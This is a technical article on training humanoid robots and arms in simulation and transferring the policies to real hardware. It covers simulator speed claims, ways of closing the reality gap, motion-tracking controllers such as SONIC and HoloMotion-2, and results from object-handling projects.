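NVIDIA's two speed claims for Newton use different baselines. On one RTX PRO 6000 card, MuJoCo Warp ran 252 times as fast as MJX, an earlier GPU version of MuJoCo, on walking and 475 times as fast on handling objects. These figures reflect how slow MJX was on such tasks. The gain over NVIDIA's own previous setup is much smaller. In one benchmark, in which a robot hand worked from camera images, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with PhysX.

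### Other simulators

MuJoCo is the main alternative, though Isaac now includes part of it. *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025), a paper on humanoid control, describes Isaac Gym as built for running many simulations at once, and MuJoCo as particularly suitable for contact-rich work and for controllers that plan with a physics model. Genesis, an open-source simulator that a university-led group released in December 2024, simulates rigid objects, cloth and liquids in one program. ManiSkill, also open-source, focuses on robots handling objects and runs on PhysX.

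ManiSkill's *Performance Benchmarking* page reports that, on the cart-pole task with an RTX 4090, ManiSkill was faster than Isaac Lab in most settings and used much less graphics memory. The developers warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Isaac Lab traced rays of light to draw its images while ManiSkill used a simpler, less realistic method. They also tested an old version of Isaac Lab, 1.2.0.

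NVIDIA's and ManiSkill's figures share a weakness because each developer chose the task and settings for testing its own product. Steps per second also don't measure accuracy. An engine can double its speed by letting the solver stop sooner, and the difference would hardly show in a cart-pole task, which involves no contact. ManiSkill and Isaac Lab both ran PhysX in that comparison, with settings matched as closely as possible, so it couldn't show which simulator's contact forces are closer to a real robot's.

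## Moving walking and balance from simulation to real robots

A policy that walks well in Isaac Lab has adapted to the simulator's physics, which differ from the real robot's in many small ways. Roboticists call these differences the reality gap. For walking and balance, they have narrowed the gap enough that a humanoid trained only in simulation can run, dance and turn cartwheels on a real floor.

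### Where the gap comes from

When a team copies a network from a simulated Unitree G1 to a real one, the real torso's center of mass may be, say, two centimeters further back than in simulation because the scene file left out a cable or a battery bracket. The laboratory floor may also be more slippery than the simulated one.

The motors often cause larger errors, because real motors weaken as they heat up. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found the G1's ankles especially hard to model because the motors drive them through a mechanical linkage.

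Timing matters too, because a knee swinging at 300 degrees a second turns 6 degrees in the 20 milliseconds between two commands. A late sensor reading therefore gives a position the leg has already left. The readings also contain errors. If a hip sensor is off by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, a leg 60 centimeters long puts the foot 6 millimeters from where the policy expects it. The robot also usually has no sensor that directly measures how fast its body moves over the ground, so its computer has to estimate this from the motion of the legs, typically by assuming that the foot on the floor isn't slipping.

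In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested NVIDIA's whole-body controller of the same name on 124 movements, both in simulation and on a real G1. The average position error, measured relative to the robot's own body, rose only from 22.3 to 25.7 millimeters. The upper body was almost as accurate as in simulation, but the error at the feet nearly doubled, from 29.0 to 53.7 millimeters. The feet hit the floor, so friction, impact and the ankles all affect their motion, whereas the arms mostly move through air.

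### Randomizing the simulator

With domain randomization, developers don't try to find the right physical values. They give each simulated robot a different set, so the policy has to cope with all of them, and the real robot should then be just one more variation. In symbols, training looks for the network parameters θ that maximize

J(θ) = E_{ξ ~ P} [ E( r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ) ]

where ξ is one complete set of values (friction, center of mass and so on) and P is the distribution from which the developers draw it. The inner average covers the policy's attempts in a simulator with those values, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

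For SONIC, Luo and colleagues varied the static friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.6 and shifted the center of mass by up to 10 centimeters. They also shoved the simulated robots at random, changing their speed by up to half a meter per second, and added errors to the movements the robots had to follow.

If the range is too wide, the policy becomes too cautious. A robot moving at 2 meters per second needs at least 20 centimeters to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 1.0, and 68 centimeters on one with 0.3. A policy that can't distinguish between these floors has to walk as if every floor were slippery. If the range is too narrow, it may not cover the conditions the real robot meets. The formula also averages over all conditions, so a policy that falls on the worst 2% of floors can still score higher than one that walks cautiously on all of them.

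In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) blame excessive randomization for much of the jitter and poor motion quality in earlier work. They randomized only the friction, the zero positions of the joints and the torso's center of mass, added random shoves, and focused on modeling the robot accurately.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

The opposite approach is system identification. Engineers record how the real robot responds to a series of commands, replay the commands in the simulator with many different parameter values, and keep the values that best reproduce the robot's response. Gao and colleagues tried this with the G1's center of mass, its base mass, and the controller strengths of 23 joints.

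The search can adjust only the parameters on its list. If the real robot differs from the simulated one because its ankle has slack, and no parameter describes slack, the search will settle on a wrong mass that compensates in the recorded movements but makes the simulation of other movements less accurate. The fitted values also go out of date as motors heat up and parts wear.

The learned motor network from the last section predicts torque from recent commands and joint movements, so it can capture some of what the list leaves out, such as gear friction and lag. But Gao and colleagues point out that many widely used robots can't supply the torque measurements needed to train it. It is also reliable only for the kinds of movement in its training recordings, so a network trained on walking may predict the wrong torque for landing from a jump.

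Developers can also make the motors matter less. Liao and colleagues kept the joints soft by setting the stiffness k and damping d in the motor formula from the last section to

k = I·ω² and d = 2·I·ζ·ω

where I is the motor's inertia as felt at the joint, ω corresponds to a slow natural frequency of 10 cycles a second, and ζ = 2 damps the joint heavily. Stiff joints follow commands more exactly in simulation, but on a real robot they amplify sensor noise and pass on the shock of each footstep.

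### Teachers, students and adaptation

Developers training a robot to walk in simulation have privileged information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact friction of the floor. They can pass it on through the teacher and student policies described in the last section. The teacher gets the exact friction, masses and forces, while the student gets only the sensor readings that a real robot has. To stop small copying errors from building up, the student controls the simulated robot while the teacher labels each situation with the right response.

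The student can't copy decisions that depend on things it can't sense. If the teacher shortens its step before a wet tile but not a dry one, a student without cameras gets the same readings before both and learns a step length in between. Copying also leaves errors that only practice removes. In *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a student by imitation, and it completed 48.9% of unseen movements in simulation, averaged over four kinds of movement. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 76.8%, slightly above the teacher's 75.1%.

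Luo et al., Liao et al. and Gao et al. instead gave privileged information to PPO's critic. The critic makes better predictions when it has the simulation's exact state, and it isn't needed after training. The policy trains from the start on the readings a real robot would have.

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for a robot to estimate hidden conditions while it walks. A base policy receives a compact summary of friction, load and other conditions, and a second network, the adaptation module, learns to infer that summary from the robot's recent commands and movements. For example, if the legs move less than usual for a given command, the robot is probably carrying a load. A four-legged A1 robot trained only in simulation crossed rocks, sand, long vegetation and stairs.

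The method can detect a slippery floor only after a foot starts to slip, which is a smaller problem for four-legged robots than for two-legged ones. Later controllers often use the same idea without a separate module. SONIC's network receives the last ten sets of sensor readings and commands, covering 0.2 seconds, and can infer such conditions from them.

### Learning a correction from real runs

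ASAP, which Gao and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, uses the real robot's failures to repair the simulator. They first train a policy in simulation, run it on the real robot and record every state s and action a. They then start the simulator from each recorded state and train a second network, π^Δ, to adjust the action until the simulated robot ends up where the real one did:

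next state = f_sim(s, a + π^Δ(s, a))

If the real motors are too weak for a jump, the correction policy π^Δ learns to reduce the leg commands, so the simulated robot also fails to jump. Gao and colleagues then freeze π^Δ and continue training the original policy in this corrected simulator, where it learns to jump with weaker legs. They remove π^Δ before putting the policy on the real robot, because its motors are already weak.

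One comparison of ways to close the gap between simulation and reality used the simulator Genesis in place of a real robot and replayed its recorded actions in Isaac Gym. The table shows how far the body ended up from its recorded position.

| Method | After 0.25 seconds | After 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected simulator | 19.8 mm | 82.5 mm |
| System identification | 19.3 mm | 76.5 mm |
| Network that corrects the predicted motion | 20.0 mm | 50.2 mm |
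| Network that corrects the action (ASAP) | 19.0 mm | 36.9 mm |

All the methods give similar results after a quarter of a second, but differences appear later because each small error changes the starting point for the next step.

On the real G1, ASAP reduced the position error from 61.2 to 50.2 millimeters for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimeters for a basketball celebration that was not used to train the correction. But Gao and colleagues needed more than 400 recorded clips to correct all 23 joints, and the violent movements overheated the motors until two G1 robots broke. They instead corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. This wear makes the method hard to repeat for every new robot. Liao and colleagues later got the G1 to do cartwheels without any learned correction.

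### Motion tracking

A walking reward like the one in the last section teaches only walking, and a team that also wants the robot to crouch or reach has to design new rewards for each. Motion tracking avoids this by rewarding the robot for matching recordings of people moving, so the same reward works for every movement.

Developers first have to retarget the recordings to the robot's body, as Zheng and colleagues did for hands. The G1 is about 1.35 meters tall, and its limbs have different proportions from a person's. Gao and colleagues adjust a digital human figure until its proportions match the robot's, then search for the poses that bring 12 body parts closest to the recorded ones. Some movements can't be carried over, so Luo and colleagues removed stair climbing and sitting from SONIC's data, which reduced it from about 700 hours to 611.

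In each time step, the robot earns points for having its body parts in the right places. SONIC's most heavily weighted term concerns the head, wrists and ankles:

reward = 2 · exp(−e² / 0.1²)

where e² is the average squared distance, in square meters, between those five points and their targets. If all five are 5 centimeters off, the robot gets 1.56 of the 2 points. At 10 centimeters it gets 0.74, and at 20 centimeters almost nothing. Other terms compare body angles and speeds, and penalties discourage jerky commands and joints pushed to their limits.

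In BeyondMimic, Liao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University used only 25 recordings of about three minutes each, with the same training settings for all of them. They divided the recordings into one-second pieces and trained more on the pieces where the robot kept failing. With this extra training, the policy learned three of the long recordings in 8,000 to 10,000 training updates, whereas it still failed on them after 30,000 updates without it.

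The policies completed all 25 recordings in a second simulator. On a real G1, Liao and colleagues tried 29 difficult clips from these recordings, including two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn. The clips show the method's range but don't give a failure rate. The robot occasionally failed when its estimate of its position drifted, particularly while getting up from the ground.

### Scaling up with SONIC

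Luo and colleagues trained one controller, SONIC, on far more data. It has 42 million parameters and learned from 611 hours of motion capture, or more than 100 million frames. Training took about a week on 128 GPUs, or roughly 21,000 GPU-hours. Each GPU simulated 4,096 robots, and the run amounted to about 400 years of practice.

In simulation, the largest version completed 99.6% of movements of kinds it had not seen in training, and the smallest, with 1.2 million parameters, completed 98.0%. The real G1 completed 123 of the 124 movements, each tried only once. The success criterion used in simulation ignores sideways drift, so a robot that gradually wandered off course could still pass.

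Outside tests confirm the value of scale but also show that SONIC often fails at ground-level movements. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) reports that a version of SONIC trained with only about 40 hours of motion and 1,100 GPU-hours completed 90.0% of 8,802 unseen movements in simulation, against 98.4% for the version NVIDIA released. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the released controller on new recordings of professional performers. In simulation, it completed 93.8% of everyday movements but only 20.1% of those at ground level, such as kneeling, rolling and getting up.

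Developers disagree about which part of scaling matters. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, argue that the actual training data in PPO are the robots' simulated attempts. Simulating more robots therefore increases the amount of data, while more recordings help only if they add variety. Liu, Ma and colleagues reported results consistent with this, though they train their controller differently. It reached an average success rate of about 73 to 74% with 300 hours of recordings and only 74.7% with the full 2,971 hours.

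### The strongest controllers of 2026

HoloMotion-2, which the Chinese company Horizon Robotics published in November 2026, has the best published figures on the HumanTracker movements among controllers that use only a real robot's sensor readings. Its training took 979 GPU-hours, about a twentieth of SONIC's, though on different chips. Much of the saving comes from a neural network that learns to imitate the simulator's physics. Like the Newton engine, this network is differentiable, so training can improve the policy directly over several steps at a time.

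| Simulated HumanTracker test | SONIC | HoloMotion-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday movements | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Jumps, kicks and fast dancing | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| Movements that involve objects | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Ground-level movements | 19.5% | 28.7% |
| Average error per joint | 7.1° | 3.3° |

HoloMotion-2 is more accurate and better at the hardest movements, but no better at everyday ones. Another controller, Humanoid-GPT, had scored higher than SONIC in three of the four groups in tests by Liu, Qi and colleagues. Liu, Ma and colleagues left Humanoid-GPT out because its test program used exact pelvis errors from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't know.

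HoloMotion-2 can also work from a planner that specifies only where the pelvis, wrists and ankles should be, and only every 0.2 to 1 second. The controller fills in the rest. Such sparse commands suit the foundation models above the controller, which run more slowly. In simulation, the body stayed within about 6 centimeters of the intended movement, compared with 13 for METATRON, an earlier controller of this kind.

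A tracker copies its recording even if a low bar is in the way. *OneSteer* (October 2026) describes a controller that predicts the robot's next movements, checks them against a map from the robot's own laser scanner and changes the plan before a collision. A real G1 passed under a 1.1-meter bar in four of five attempts, but hit it without the correction. The robot also completed 27 ordinary tracking trials without falling.

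### How a GR00T model commands the controller

A GR00T model has to send commands for the legs even when a task mostly uses the hands. *OpenHLM* (2026) describes the setup NVIDIA released for GR00T N1.6 on the G1, in which the model issues arm, hand and general body commands, and a separate controller turns the body commands into steps while keeping the robot upright. NVIDIA's *GR00T-WholeBodyControl Documentation* calls this controller "decoupled". The model doesn't have to handle balance, but it also can't specify where to put a particular foot, so it is hard to make the robot step on a pedal.

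SONIC lets the model control the whole body through what Luo and colleagues call a universal token. The token consists of 64 numbers, each rounded to one of 32 levels, that describe a short stretch of movement. Training uses three encoders, one each for robot movements, human movements and a mixture of the two, and pushes them to produce the same token for the same movement.

To teach a task, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset and ankle trackers controls the robot while the computer records camera images and tokens. GR00T N1.5 then learns to predict the tokens from the images. At run time it outputs 78 numbers, 64 for the token and 14 for the hand joint angles. SONIC combines the token with the robot's latest sensor readings and sends targets to the G1's 29 body joints 50 times a second.

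On three tasks, N1.5 succeeded 68% of the time when it predicted tokens and 27% when it predicted full body poses. Predicting poses led to jerky movements, and Luo and colleagues attribute this to the controller amplifying small errors in the poses.

The hardest task required the robot to walk to a table, pick up a soda can, walk to a bin, open the lid with a foot pedal and throw the can in. It succeeded in six of ten attempts, about the rate expected if each of the five steps worked 90% of the time. Reaching 95% would require each step to work about 99% of the time. NVIDIA released SONIC in February 2026 and has since published version 1.1, which it intends partly for models like GR00T.

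### Why walking transfers, and where it still fails

Walking suits simulation because most of the physics concerns the robot's own body. The manufacturer knows its masses and lengths, and they are the same in every room. The difficult part, contact with the floor, is brief at each touchdown, and the controller can correct errors 50 times a second. Walking also tolerates imprecision. With SONIC, the robot's feet were more than 5 centimeters off on average and it still completed nearly every movement, whereas a hand that far off would miss a cup.

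The failures occur where these conditions no longer hold. Kneeling and rolling score low because the knees, hips and hands all touch the floor at once. Soft surfaces change the contact in ways the simulator didn't model. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) reports that a G1 trained on firm ground could squat on a mattress without falling, but that stable walking there would need dedicated training.

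A robot needs to see to climb stairs and cross gaps. *Physical AI* (2026) describes Gallant, a system that gives the G1 two laser scanners on its torso and a three-dimensional map, which records low ceilings as well as ground heights. The map has to be ready before the robot's head reaches a low ceiling.

Without an outside reference, a tracker can detect how the robot's limbs are placed relative to its body but not where it is in the room, so the robot's position can drift. In simulation with HoloMotion-2, the robot's body parts were off by about 2 centimeters relative to its body and 10 centimeters relative to the room. According to *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026), an operator or a higher-level policy has to correct the drift.

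### Falls, choreography and autonomous work

There is little evidence of how well simulation-trained humanoids walk and balance in ordinary surroundings. RMA's outdoor trials are still a good example of a policy tested on unprepared ground, but they used a four-legged robot. Most of the humanoid evidence comes from staged tests, in which researchers push the robot or give it a fixed set of movements to reproduce, then count completed trials instead of measuring the hours between falls.

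*Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that a real G1 completed 120 of 125 trials without a fall, safety shutdown or loss of control. The five failures came with the most exaggerated styles of movement.

Luo and colleagues warn that SONIC may lose balance in extreme conditions, and they have not formally analyzed its safety during prolonged use. If a joint moves too fast, their software stops the policy and lets all the joints yield slowly, so the robot neither goes limp nor pushes back against whoever is holding it.

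Many impressive humanoid performances are choreographed. The robot is given the whole movement in advance and only has to stay upright while doing it. In autonomous work, it has to decide from its cameras what to do next, and the same model of robot is far less reliable at this.

| Real G1 trials | Source of the movements | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| SONIC, varied human movements | Recordings | 123 of 124 |
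| OneSteer, nine whole-body sequences | Recordings | 27 of 27 |
| SONIC with GR00T N1.5, five tasks | Model using the robot's camera | 75% on average |
| HoloMotion-2 with HoloBrain-0.5, two household tasks | Model using the robot's sensors | 33 of 40 |
| GR00T N1.7, six everyday tasks | Model using the robot's camera | 22 of 60 |

The last row comes from *Z-sight* (2026), which presents a competing model that succeeded 44 times on the same tasks. The tasks differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the models, but all the autonomous systems perform far worse than the trackers.

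Teleoperation can make a robot look more independent than it is. Liu, Ma and colleagues show a G1 standing on one leg, pressing a bin's pedal with the other foot and dropping trash inside, while a person controls it remotely. A robot running GR00T N1.5 and SONIC opened a bin with the pedal autonomously in seven of ten attempts.

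## Moving object handling from simulation to real robots

Simulation has helped robots walk more than it has helped them handle objects. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA paper on a humanoid that carries objects between tables, describes a "sweet spot" for walking, where developers randomize a few quantities such as terrain and mass and the policy then works on the real floor. It concludes that nobody has found an equivalent for handling objects.

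### What a simulator has to get right

The manufacturer of a robot arm knows the arm's masses and lengths, but whether the arm can plug an Ethernet cable into a server also depends on the plug, the socket, the cable and the camera.

| Quantity | What happens if the simulator has it wrong |
|---|---|
| Shapes of plug and socket | The simulated plug slides in where the real one jams |
| Friction between them | The arm learns a searching motion that sticks on the rim |
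| Force that clicks the latch | The arm stops pushing too early or damages the port |
| Weight and stiffness of the cable | The cable pulls the plug askew as the arm moves |
| Grip of the fingers | The plug turns in the hand while the arm pushes |
| Position and angle of the camera | The arm aims beside the socket |

Inserting a plug leaves little room for error. If the socket has 0.2 millimeters of play and the plug is 10 millimeters deep, the plug can tilt by only about one degree before it wedges. A plug that lands on the rim slides toward the opening only if the arm pushes at more than about 17 degrees from straight with a friction coefficient of 0.3, or 31 degrees with 0.6. A policy that learned to search at 20 degrees would get stuck at the higher friction. A one-degree error in the camera's angle shifts the estimated position of a socket 40 centimeters away by 7 millimeters. Xue and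 colleagues found that the camera angle differs between individual Unitree G1 robots and can drift over time on the same one.

A walking robot can be centimeters off and correct itself with the next footstep. But when a robot handles a plug, its fingers hold the plug for the whole task, so a small error in their simulated friction can build up.

Xue and colleagues add that engineers could simulate almost any single job well, such as scooping rice or cutting garlic, but each job needs its own tuning. They argue that doing this for all the boxes, clothes and foods of daily life may take more work than collecting real data. Engineers also have to write and tune a reward for every job. Robot hands add further errors, because finger motors often have friction, slack and overheating that the simulator leaves out.

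### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Developers can accept an imperfect simulator and add some real recordings. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested this on six tasks, three with a Franka arm in a kitchen and three with the Fourier GR-1 humanoid. They trained Diffusion Policy, the imitation method that NVIDIA had compared with N1, to minimize

L = α·L_sim + (1 − α)·L_real

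where L_sim and L_real are the errors in imitating simulated and real demonstrations, and α is the share of training examples that come from simulation.

Each arm task had 50 real demonstrations and each humanoid task had 20. The team added two kinds of simulated data. Some came from kitchen datasets that other projects had made for other tasks. The rest came from "digital cousins", scenes with the same robot, goal and types of object as the real task that don't replicate the real scene exactly. In these scenes, MimicGen turned 100 recordings per arm task into 10,000 demonstrations, and its two-handed version turned 10 recordings per humanoid task into 1,000.

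| Training data | Average success on the real robots |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45% |
| Real and existing simulated data | About 75% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81% |
| All three | 83% |

The task of closing a cabinet door inflates the average gain because its success rate rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average success rate still rises from 52% to 80%.

On a task of moving a cup, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the policy did best at α = 0.99, with 95% success. An equal mix did worse, and success fell to 60% when α went higher still. This may be because of how often each real demonstration appears in training. At α = 0.5, each one appears 50 times as often as each simulated one, so the network can memorize the 20 real ones. At 0.99 it appears about half as often, and at 0.999 only a twentieth as often, which leaves little real data to correct the simulator's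 errors.

Simulated data helped most where the real recordings had gaps. On the GR-1, success with unfamiliar objects rose from 10% to 80%, and success with the cup in places that no real demonstration covered rose from 43% to 100%. The Franka arm gained less, going from 33% to 50% and from 11% to 28%, respectively. When the simulated camera didn't roughly match the real one, success on the GR-1's cup task fell from 95% to 70%.

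*HyperSim* (2026) also uses this loss, with α set just below 1 so that a small amount of real data supplements a much larger simulated set. NVIDIA says it trained GR00T N1.6 on both simulated kitchen and household tasks and recordings from several real robots.

Maddukuri and colleagues mostly tested picking up and putting down objects, so their results don't cover tasks like plugging in an Ethernet cable. They left precise insertion for later work and described soft objects and liquids as difficult to simulate accurately.

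### Training without real demonstrations

*DoorGym* (2019), an early attempt, describes a Baxter robot that learned in simulation to pull open a door. Its success rate dropped from 70% in simulation to 59% in 100 real trials, and its average time rose from 5 seconds to about 16. A trial counted as a success once the door had moved 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, gave a G1 a harder version of the task. The robot had to walk up to a door, work a lever or push bar and go through, using only an ordinary color camera and its own joint and balance sensors. They trained their system, DoorMan, in Isaac Lab with the teacher-student method used for many walking controllers, on doors with random sizes, hinges, latches and handles.

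The teacher at first learned to avoid the handle, because clumsy early grabs brought more penalties than rewards. The team fixed this by saving snapshots of the simulation whenever a robot reached a new stage, and starting some attempts from them. With 100 snapshots per stage, the teacher reached every stage within about 1,700 updates, but without any, it never learned to grasp the handle. On a real robot, someone would have to set up each half-finished attempt by hand.

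Visual variety mattered just as much. In simulation, the success rate on doors the robot had to pull was 5% when every training door was plain gray, 66% with random solid colors and varied lighting, and 81% with realistic materials and varied lighting.

On real doors, DoorMan succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert teleoperators and 60% for beginners using the same whole-body controller. DoorMan was also faster than both groups. Teleoperators often misjudged the spring in the handle, which they couldn't feel, and a policy that imitates them inherits such limits.

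VIRAL's G1 walks between two tables, puts down one object, picks up another and turns around. The real robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive attempts, at 20.2 seconds each. An expert teleoperator never failed but took 21.4 seconds, and a beginner succeeded 73% of the time.

VIRAL used no real-world demonstrations, but people recorded 200 demonstrations in the simulator to provide starting points for training. The teacher's success rate was nearly 95% with these demonstrations and stayed below 10% without them. The team also measured the real hand's movements to set the simulated finger motors, and matched the simulated camera to the real one by eye. The teacher trained on 16 GPUs and the student on 64. Teachers trained on one or two GPUs never became reliable.

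MolmoBot, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a general policy for handling many objects in many rooms. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how scripted planners with access to the position of everything in the simulator produced 1.7 million demonstrations with random lighting, textures, friction and camera positions, from which a vision-language-action model then learned. In 120 real pick-and-place trials with a Franka arm, across four settings, it succeeded 79.2% of the time. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then on recordings from the same type of arm, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

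The paper credits the data for this lead, but its results suggest that the model also contributed. A copy of the older π0 design that Ai2 trained on the same simulated data scored 46.5%, only slightly above π0.5. With 120 trials, that difference could be chance. Much of the remaining lead must come from MolmoBot's newer design and vision-language model. The paper also attributes the transfer to scale and diversity, but in its tests only adding demonstrations reliably improved results on the real robot. Adding rooms made little difference, and the benefit of adding types of object soon leveled off.

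MolmoBot did much worse at opening real doors with a wheeled two-armed robot. It grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interfered. In simulation, the same policy succeeded 77.7% of the time.

Tight fits have been hard too. NVIDIA's research digest *R²D²* reports that a policy trained in simulation to fit a square nut and a round nut onto matching pegs succeeded 35% of the time on the real robot. Of the tasks in these results, this one is the most like plugging in a cable.

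### Generating the scenes and motions

GRAIL, an NVIDIA system and a finalist for the best paper award at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, removes the teleoperator even from the simulator. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, generate the demonstrations in these steps:

1. Software places a 3D model of an object in a virtual room, next to a virtual person with the G1's proportions.
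2. A commercial video generator continues a picture of that scene into a video of the person handling the object.
3. Other software recovers the 3D motion of the body, hands and object from the video.
4. A policy built on SONIC learns in Isaac Lab to reproduce the motion with a simulated G1.
5. A second policy learns to do the task from the simulated robot's head camera.

The video shows a person because video generators have learned more about people handling objects than about robots doing so. Step 3 is much easier than with ordinary video because the software sets the object's size and the camera's position instead of having to estimate them.

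The team produced more than 20,000 sequences with 1,000 objects and 1,000 arrangements of stairs, slopes and curbs. A real G1 then picked up five familiar kinds of object in 84% of trials and five new ones in 80%, with ten trials per object. Success rates ranged from 100% for a spray can to 50% for a lint roller. A separate policy climbed stairs with 90% success.

In a comparison in simulation, SONIC by itself followed the body motions most accurately but moved the object correctly in only 39.7% of attempts. Adding a small network that tracks the object and controls the fingers raised the success rate to 81.4%, although the body followed the motions slightly less closely.

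GRAIL's robot hands can only open or close in preset shapes, which is enough for a tea box but not for turning a plug to line it up with a socket. The method also needs a 3D model of every object. It discards many sequences because the generated video is inconsistent or the hands hide the object.

### Copying one real scene

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular place, such as the server rack where the cable has to go. Engineers film the rack and reconstruct its appearance from the video, often with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft colored blobs that together reproduce its appearance from any angle. *LEGS* (2026) uses such a reconstruction to fine-tune vision-language-action models for humanoids without teleoperation.

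The blobs record only what the rack looks like, so engineers still have to add solid shapes for the simulated plug to collide with, along with the friction, the stiffness of the cable and the force of the latch. A twin also copies only one rack, so a policy trained only in that twin may fail if the next rack has its sockets upside down. Maddukuri and colleagues therefore preferred digital cousins, which take less work and vary more.

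A digital twin can help a great deal when the task stays the same. NVIDIA's researchers had a person teleoperate a humanoid through a can-sorting task a few times, replayed the recordings in a digital twin, and used DexMimicGen, the two-handed version of MimicGen, to generate more demonstrations from them. The resulting policy sorted real cans with 90% success, while a policy trained on the human demonstrations alone never succeeded. The comparison shows that more data from the same scene helps, but not how the policy would perform at another table.

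Google DeepMind also starts from real video for Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model introduced on 10 November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). A separate Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, turns real videos into thousands of simulated trials, builds digital twins and analyzes failures to suggest corrections, according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026), an AI-written summary of a news report. If this works reliably, it would reduce the engineering effort that Xue and colleagues consider the main obstacle. But the summary includes no comparison of policies with and without the simulated trials, so Gemini Robotics 2.5's 96% success in a Mercedes-Benz factory trial can't be credited to them.

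Google has also tested robot policies in generated video instead of a physics engine. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes these tests, which included situations unlike those in the policies' training. Developers don't have to specify the friction of a socket in such a simulator, but they also can't look it up or correct it.

### Improving a foundation model in simulation

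The company MicroAGI trains GR00T 2 further with reinforcement learning in simulation so that a YAM arm can swap Ethernet cables. Newton simulates the bending cable, Isaac Lab 3.0 runs the training, and AI agents build and calibrate the simulated scenes, Docca reported. The agents do part of the measuring and tuning that engineers would otherwise do for every new kind of plug.

Starting from a foundation model makes the reward much simpler. A policy that starts with random movements will almost never plug in a cable by accident, so developers would have to reward each step toward the socket. If GR00T 2 succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 4,096 simulated arms produce about four successes per round, and rewarding only the click of the latch may be enough.

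DoorMan's last training stage works this way. It uses a variant of PPO called GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares attempts with one another:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i replaces the advantage in the PPO formula. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets an advantage of +3.0 and each failure −0.33, so rare successes have a strong effect. Once 60 of 100 succeed, the values are +0.82 and −1.22, and training mostly discourages the failures. During this stage, the success rate of DoorMan's student in simulation rose from 50–70% to 81–86%. The reward depended on little more than whether the robot got through the door, with penalties for rough movements. The student also learned to keep the handle in view, which its teacher had never needed to do.

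Docca gives no success rate for MicroAGI's cables. The nearest published figures for GR00T 2 are the success rates of 88 to 96% that NVIDIA reported on three precise insertion tasks after reinforcement learning. MicroAGI's project is still a good test because an Ethernet cable is soft, has a latch and must fit tightly.

### How much simulation contributes

*MolmoB0T* argues that the main barrier to general-purpose handling is a shortage of large, varied and open simulations rather than the gap between simulation and the real world. Xue, Ben and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, although their own robot learned without real demonstrations. They write that a few days of good teleoperation can often beat months of simulation work on a particular task, because the operator shows the robot what success looks like and nobody has to write a reward. They think simulation alone cannot produce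 general-purpose handling in the near future.

The table groups the results by how much real robot data each policy used.

| Policy and task | Real demonstrations | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| VIRAL, carrying objects between tables | None | 92% |
| DoorMan, opening doors | None | 83% |
| GRAIL, picking up new objects | None | 80% |
| MolmoBot, picking and placing | None | 79% |
| NVIDIA's nut assembly | None | 35% |
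| DexMimicGen, sorting cans | A few, multiplied in a twin | 90% |
| Co-training, six tasks | 20 or 50 per task, mixed with simulated ones | 83% |
| GR00T 2, 50 tasks | Five per task, for post-training | 95% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks and robots differ. They show that policies trained without real-world data now work well when objects are rigid and the fit is loose. VIRAL and DoorMan each needed a reward function, a set of scenes and weeks of tuning for one task, whereas GR00T 2 took on 50 tasks with a few minutes of demonstrations for each.

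GR00T 2 is also the best evidence that human video is useful for training robots, since it made up most of the model's pretraining. A video of a person wetting filter paper shows how wet paper behaves, so no one has to model it. NVIDIA's decision to pretrain mainly on video is especially significant because the company sells the hardware for simulation. But video doesn't record how hard the fingers press, and plugging in a cable depends on that. A simulator provides forces at every step, even if they are only approximately right.

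Practice on a real robot provides the right forces by definition. Physical Intelligence has made the strongest case for it. Its robots attempted jobs such as making espresso and assembling boxes while people stepped in to correct mistakes, and training then favored the actions that had turned out better than expected. The company reported in 2025 that this roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. In its later tests, the general model π0.7 matched the models specialized for single tasks through this method, without such practice on each job. This suggests that a better general model can replace some of the practice.

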